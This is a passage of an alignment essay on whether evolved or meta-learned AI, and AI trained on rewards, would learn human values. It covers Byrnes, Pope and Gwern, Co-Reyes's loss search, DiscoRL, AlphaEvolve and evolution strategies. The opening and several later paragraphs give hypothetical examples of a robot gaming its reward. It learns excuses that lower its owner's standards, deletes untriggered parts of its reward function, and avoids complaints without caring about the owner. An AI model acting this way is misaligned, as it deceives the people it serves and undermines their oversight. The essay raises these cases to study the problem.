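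If the owner's satisfaction sets the weights, the robot also has years to learn which excuses work and how to lower the owner's standards instead of meeting them.

Byrnes points out that an agent that keeps learning has an advantage in unfamiliar situations, because they become familiar once it has tried them. This doesn't help with situations it deliberately avoids or actions it can't undo. He also notes that in most such designs, a part of the reward function that has never been triggered doesn't affect the agent's goals. An agent that understood this might even delete that part before it could take effect. If a robot were trained from reward alone, with a severe penalty for destroying keepsakes, the penalty wouldn't affect its choices until it had destroyed one.

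## What evolutionary search might fail to deliver

Silver and Sutton's agent would learn from its own experience, but people would still write its learning algorithm. Nobody designed human learning, which suggests another route to capable AI, in which a computer searches for the learning algorithm.

### Variation, scoring and selection

Evolutionary search repeatedly makes altered copies of some candidates, scores them, and uses the better ones as parents for the next round. A candidate can be anything that a computer can copy, alter and score, such as a program or the weights of a neural network. Nobody has to know why a candidate scores well or work out in advance which alteration would improve it.

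*Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues, 2021) used this method to look for a better loss function, the formula that a reinforcement learner is trained to minimise. The search kept a population of 300 formulas. In each cycle, it drew 25 of them at random, copied the best one and usually replaced one operation in the copy. It then trained agents with the new formula, scored the formula by how much reward the agents earned, and removed the oldest formula from the population. The best formula in the population had only a one in twelve chance of being in any draw, so the search also copied weaker ones, which helps to keep a population varied. It tried about 20,000 formulas in 72 hours.

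The evolutionary search is an outer algorithm that alters the formulas, and the reinforcement learner that uses them is the inner algorithm. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021) applies the same terms to ordinary training. When developers train a network to play Pac-Man, the outer algorithm is usually gradient descent, which adjusts the network's weights step by step to improve its results. The inner algorithm is the network, which turns pixels into moves. In human evolution, natural selection was the outer algorithm and the brain was the inner one.

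Unlike a finished Pac-Man player, a brain keeps learning, and it learns much faster than natural selection changes brains. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation. Over those 20 years, natural selection only slightly changes how common different genes are.

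### What selection supplied in humans

The human genome fits in less than a gigabyte, and only part of it could describe anything a person knows. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has more than 100 trillion connections. From these figures, Byrnes infers that people learn nearly all their knowledge after birth. A reader pointed out that the number of connections doesn't measure how much information they store. Byrnes accepted the correction but thinks his conclusion holds even on very cautious assumptions.

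In Byrnes's account, the genome specifies a general learning algorithm, which builds a world model and plans with it, and a separate system that calculates reward. Genes could not have specified the owner's attachment to their father's letter, since people have been writing letters for only a few thousand years. The attachment formed during the owner's life, after genes had supplied a brain able to learn what handwriting is and recognize whose it is, along with drives that make a parent's company rewarding.

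Natural selection therefore produced the machinery for a world model, a planner and an evaluator, but most of what the evaluator assigns value to is learned from experience. An evolutionary search for a machine design would produce whatever raised the score used for selection, which might be quite different from this arrangement.

### How a search could leave out a part

Suppose developers evolve the household robot in simulated flats and score each candidate by how tidy the flat is at the end of the day. The winning robot tidies very well. The developers then want it to act on what its owner values.

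Developers may find nowhere to put those values. In a planner built on a separate world model, they know which numbers are the latent state and can attach a new evaluator to them. An evolutionary search might not keep these parts separate. The robot's preference for bare floors might be spread over thousands of connections that also predict where objects will fall, so changing the preference would damage the predictions. Byrnes describes a similar possibility, in which a search discovers a learning algorithm and its reward calculator "tangled together into a big black box", though he considers it unlikely. The theorem that general agents encode a world model, regardless of how developers made them, is of limited help because it doesn't show where in the network the model is.

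So far this is only an argument, and the closest observed result is fairly encouraging. Bush and colleagues could find and change the plans inside their Sokoban agent, even though nobody had designed its planner. But they knew what a plan should look like, and an evaluator for an entire flat would probably be harder to recognise.

A search can also produce goals that were only correlated with a high score. Sweet food and sex helped people's ancestors survive and have children, and people now want both for their own sake, even when sweeteners and contraceptives remove those benefits. Suppose that in every simulated flat, tidying the floor meant filling a grey box with rubbish. A robot that wants a full box would score exactly as well as one that wants a tidy floor, so selection could not distinguish them. In a real flat where the floor is already tidy, the robot that wants a full box would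 start filling it with things from the bookshelves. The gap between what selection favoured and what people want has been observed in humans. Expecting the same gap in a machine is an analogy, and Pope disputes it.

The simulated flats might also have no people in them. Modelling an owner's values would then never improve a robot's score, and acting on them could lower it. Suppose half the robots leave worn paper alone, and this lowers their score from 100 to 98. If robots leave copies in proportion to their scores, the careful ones make up about 12 per cent of the population after 100 generations and less than 2 per cent after 200. Selection can lose information that never affects the score, and it usually removes care that lowers the score. This example is also an argument, with invented numbers, but the reasoning is the same as for MuZero and the broken vase, where a theorem supports it.

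Adding simulated owners would lead selection to favour robots that model people, but only as far as people affected the score. If complaints lowered the score, selection, like training on reward, would favour robots that avoid complaints, whether or not they cared about the owner.

To care about the owner for the owner's sake, the robot would need something like human social drives, and natural selection produces those only under particular conditions. One condition is kinship. By a rule named after the biologist William Hamilton, a gene for helping a relative tends to spread when

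$$r b > c,$$

where $c$ is what helping costs the helper, $b$ is what the relative gains, both measured in offspring, and $r$ is how closely related they are. Full siblings have $r = 0.5$, so a gene for giving up one offspring to gain a sibling three would spread, because $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$. For strangers $r$ is about 0, and helping has to pay in some other way, for example because the two will meet again and the favour may be returned.

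If the search scores each robot alone, the robot has no relatives and no future dealings with anybody. If it scored teams of copies of the same robot, relatedness $r$ would be 1 within each team, and selection would favour robots that help one another, but not robots that help the owner, who shares none of their code. Repeated dealings could favour cooperation with the owner, but mainly when the owner can tell whether the robot cooperated.

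Biologists have observed that social behaviour varies with conditions like these, and that intelligence doesn't guarantee social behaviour. Octopuses, for example, solve puzzles but mostly live alone. Extending this from animals to evolved machines relies on an analogy, but a fairly good one, because Hamilton's rule depends on how selection works and not on what organisms are made of.

Developers could try to create the right conditions on purpose. This would spare them from writing social drives into a reward function, which nobody knows how to do. But they would need simulated people realistic enough to be worth caring about, or real people willing to live with thousands of generations of robots. They would also have to score how well those people's lives went, which would require a measure of human values before the search began.

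### Whether people will write the learning algorithm

Byrnes doubts that anyone will build advanced AI this way. He argues specifically against a scenario in which an outer algorithm does most of the design work and finds an inner algorithm that is the finished AI, able to learn whatever it needs by itself. In the analogy he prefers, engineers take the place of natural selection, the genome corresponds to the code they write, childhood to a training run, and an adult to the trained model.

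He first argues that engineers usually design things directly instead of evolving them. The Wright brothers borrowed ideas from soaring birds, but they did not breed generations of aircraft and select the ones that flew. Similarly, he could say in 2021 that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm.

Byrnes thinks there is a good reason for this. Automated search works best for programs that are very complicated but quick to run. An image classifier, for example, has to contain a huge amount of detail about what trucks look like, but it can process thousands of pictures a second. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on fairly simple principles, and running one may occupy a supercomputer for weeks. If each trial takes a month, a search that runs trials one at a time gets 12 results a year. Programmers would instead look at each result, form a theory about what went wrong and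 fix it themselves.

Byrnes also expects an evolved learner to run slowly. If it needs to sort a list, but the search can only build things out of matrix multiplication, it will have a clumsy imitation of sorting. He thinks this could slow it down by orders of magnitude, though he hadn't measured it. One reader, who hadn't measured it either, expected much less than a tenfold slowdown for nearly any algorithm that people care about, since developers can choose a network that suits their hardware.

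The strongest reply at the time came from the writer Gwern Branwen, who accused Byrnes of ignoring a whole field of research on evolving learning algorithms. One of Branwen's examples was the search by Co-Reyes and colleagues, which, starting from random formulas, arrived at

$$L = \left(Q(s_t,a_t) - \left(r_t + \gamma \max_a Q_{\text{targ}}(s_{t+1},a)\right)\right)^2.$$

This is the standard loss for temporal-difference learning, in which an agent corrects its estimate of future reward using the reward it has just received and its next estimate. $Q_{\text{targ}}$ is an older copy of the agent's value estimates. The search found this formula when it scored candidates on two simple control tasks. When it scored them on only one, it found a version without the discount $\gamma$.

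In another run, the search began from the standard formula and added one term, $0.1\,Q(s_t,a_t)$, which discourages the agent from overestimating future reward. Co-Reyes and colleagues had evaluated the candidates only on small, simple tasks, but the new formula also did well on Atari games. It scored 65,516 points in Road Runner, compared with 39,544 for the original.

Byrnes replied that the search had selected a formula containing at most 104 bits of information, and that people had written the thousands of lines of code around it. They had also designed the search to include temporal-difference learning among its options, so it was no surprise that the search found it.

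The figure of 104 bits looks a little low as an upper limit. A formula could have up to 20 operations of 26 kinds, so naming the operations takes up to

$$20 \times \log_2 26 \approx 94 \text{ bits}.$$

Each operation also needs inputs. Specifying them would take roughly another 95 bits if an operation could use any earlier quantity in the formula, but rules about which kinds of data fit together exclude many of the combinations, so the limit is somewhere between 94 and 190 bits. The improvement to the standard formula was one multiplication and one addition, which take only about 20 bits to specify. Even 190 bits is no more than 24 letters of ordinary computer text, so Byrnes's conclusion still holds after this correction. A formula's length doesn't measure its importance, but length matters here because people can read a formula this short and explain why it works.

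Branwen also appealed to the "Bitter Lesson", Sutton's observation that general methods which exploit more computing power keep beating methods built on human knowledge. Jeff Clune extended this trend in *AI-GAs* (2019), arguing that if learned solutions eventually replace hand-designed ones, learned learning algorithms should eventually replace hand-designed ones too. He proposed an "AI-generating algorithm" that would search for network architectures and learning algorithms and generate the environments to train them in.

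Byrnes reads the Bitter Lesson as a warning against writing facts about the world into a program, such as the value of a queen in chess, but not against writing learning algorithms. All its success stories are learning algorithms that people wrote. This reading seems fair, but it doesn't refute Clune, who claims that hand-written learning algorithms will give way to learned ones too. How soon that happens depends mainly on the cost of trials. Computing keeps getting cheaper, but Byrnes expects researchers to spend the savings on bigger models instead of more trials.

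Other readers raised a harder case for Byrnes. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, so gradient descent had produced an inner learner that nobody designed. Byrnes doesn't count it, because the model's weights stay fixed while it learns the task. But it is an observed result, and it shows that an outer algorithm can produce a useful learner by accident. This matters for value learning because GPT-3's inner learner came from human text and so learns with human concepts, which a learner evolved in empty flats would not have.

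If Byrnes is right, developers are less likely to end up with a tangled black box and more likely to end up with a robot without social drives. He expects them to write something like the neocortex's learning algorithm, ignore most of the rest of the brain, and supply whatever reward function is easy and obvious.

### Pope's case for looking at childhood instead

Pope disputes the inference from evolution to AI. People often say that natural selection "trained" humans to spread their genes, that humans use contraception anyway, and that AI systems will likewise abandon what their developers trained them to want. Pope replies that each brain starts learning afresh, so no human was trained in the ancestral environment and then released into the modern one. A modern person who uses contraception is the same kind of learner as an ancestor but behaves differently because of a different upbringing,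 as a second model would if trained on different data.

Selection also never acted on people's values directly. It shaped the learning process and the reward circuitry, and each person's values then formed from those and from the life they led. Pope adds that ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so none of them could come to value it, and selection had no such people to favour. In contrast, a person who grew up happily with dogs probably wouldn't want a future without any. Pope therefore thinks that anyone wondering what an AI will value should look at how children come to value things, because training adjusts a network's thinking directly, much as experience adjusts a brain.

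This is convincing for language models. They have a concept of a keepsake before post-training begins, so training can at least attach a motive to it. Developers may therefore be able to avoid the failure that natural selection could not.

The argument is weaker when applied to evolutionary search itself. A search that tests millions of learners, letting each learn for a lifetime before discarding it, has the same two levels as human evolution, so the analogy is close again. Pope accepts this, but considers such a search absurdly wasteful. He compares anyone who would run one to a car maker whose "insane space clowns" fit landmines as hubcaps, and whose accidents hold no lessons for ordinary car makers. As evidence of the waste, he cites a two-level method that used 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner level as on the outer one. Later researchers removed nearly all of the inner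 computation and got about the same performance.

The example of childhood is also reassuring only if the learner has drives something like a child's. One of Pope's readers imagined a snake with human intelligence that grew up among people and went to chemistry class with them. Pope agreed that it would probably come to value very different things, because its reward circuitry would be different. The same would apply to a robot that learned from reward in the same flat as the owner's children.

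### What today's searches evolve

Since 2021, researchers have built several systems that bear on this dispute.

DiscoRL, from Google DeepMind, is the best evidence that a machine can discover a learning algorithm. In *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) replaced the usual hand-written loss formula with a neural network, the meta-network, which starts out random. Many agents learn at once, each in its own game, and all use the meta-network to update themselves. The researchers then calculate how a small change in the meta-network would affect the agents' performance, and adjust the meta-network to improve that performance. DiscoRL uses gradient descent rather than mutation and selection, so it is not strictly an evolutionary search, but it has the same outer and inner levels.

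Oh and colleagues first discovered a rule using 57 Atari games, and it worked unchanged on two other collections of games. They then discovered a second version using all 103 games and tested it on three more, including Crafter and Sokoban. The rules matched or beat the best existing ones on several difficult benchmarks, and they improved as the researchers added more games and more varied ones.

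This counts against part of Byrnes's case. A network can hold far more than 190 bits, and people cannot simply read it as they can a formula. DiscoRL's agents also make extra predictions whose meaning nobody defined beforehand. Oh, Hessel and colleagues wrote in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) that it was an open question whether a search could find alternatives to basic ideas such as the value function. The DiscoRL team analysed the extra predictions and found that some anticipated large rewards, while others anticipated how undecided the agent's policy would soon be.

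These predictions are a mild, real example of the tangled robot. A developer who wanted to replace the part that judges outcomes would first have to find out which predictions are involved in judging them. Still, the researchers could work out some of what the predictions meant. People also supplied the games, the overall structure of the agents and the rewards, so DiscoRL only had to discover how to learn from those rewards.

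AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, evolves programs by having language models read earlier programs and propose changes. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), these changes draw on the logic of the parent programs and on expert advice from the user, whereas a traditional search might alter characters at random. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which uses the system to speed up calculations on encrypted data, reports that a person has to provide instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores each result. AlphaEvolve keeps the best programs but preserves some variety, for example by evolving several separate populations, called islands.

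The language models are already trained when the search begins. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve doesn't train them on the problem it is trying to solve. The paper applies a similar system to the question of how many ones a grid of zeros and ones can contain without forming certain patterns. This kind of search does best on problems like this one, where a program can check any answer exactly.

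AlphaEvolve can write learning algorithms too. In *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, researchers used it to find new ways for agents to learn games with hidden information, such as other players' cards, and the results beat the best existing methods. This fits neither side of the 2021 argument well, because no person wrote these algorithms, but the system that did had learned from human writing and produced ordinary code that people can read.

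Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, evolve the language model itself. An evolution strategy makes many copies of a network, adds different random noise $\epsilon_i$ to the weights of each, and gives each copy a score $R_i$. It then moves the original weights $\theta$ towards the noise that scored well:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\,\epsilon_i$$

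Here $N$ is the number of copies and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If copies with a slightly larger value of some weight tend to score higher, that weight goes up. Qiu and colleagues used this method, as an alternative to reinforcement learning, to adjust every weight in models with billions of them. Many researchers had assumed that it could not work for large models, because random noise has so many weights to explore.

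| System | What the search changes | What people supply | Pretrained model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Reyes and colleagues' search | A loss formula of up to 20 operations | The rest of the learner, the list of operations, tasks with rewards | No |
| DiscoRL | A network that serves as the learning rule | The agents' structure, games with rewards | No |
| AlphaEvolve | The code of a program | Instructions, starting code, an evaluator | Yes, to propose changes |
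| Evolution strategies for language models | All the weights of a language model | The model, tasks, a reward | Yes, as the starting point |

More systems followed in 2026. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites several, including CodeEvolve, an open-source coding agent, and EvoX, which is described as "meta-evolution". K-Search develops a world model alongside the low-level code it is trying to improve. These systems also appear, from their descriptions, to build on language models, and none is an attempt to evolve a mind from nothing.

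It is still unclear which approach finds the best learning algorithms. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang et al., 2025) compared several, including evolution and having language models propose code, and said such comparisons had been severely lacking.

For value learning, where a search uses a pretrained model matters more than whether it uses one. An evolution strategy that starts from a language model inherits that model's concepts, including its concept of a keepsake. A flawed score can still favour the wrong behaviour, as in reinforcement learning. AlphaEvolve also depends on a language model that has this concept, but the learning algorithms it writes do not contain it. If a robot started from random weights and learned to tidy using one of those algorithms, it would have no more knowledge of the father's letter than if a person had written the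 algorithm.
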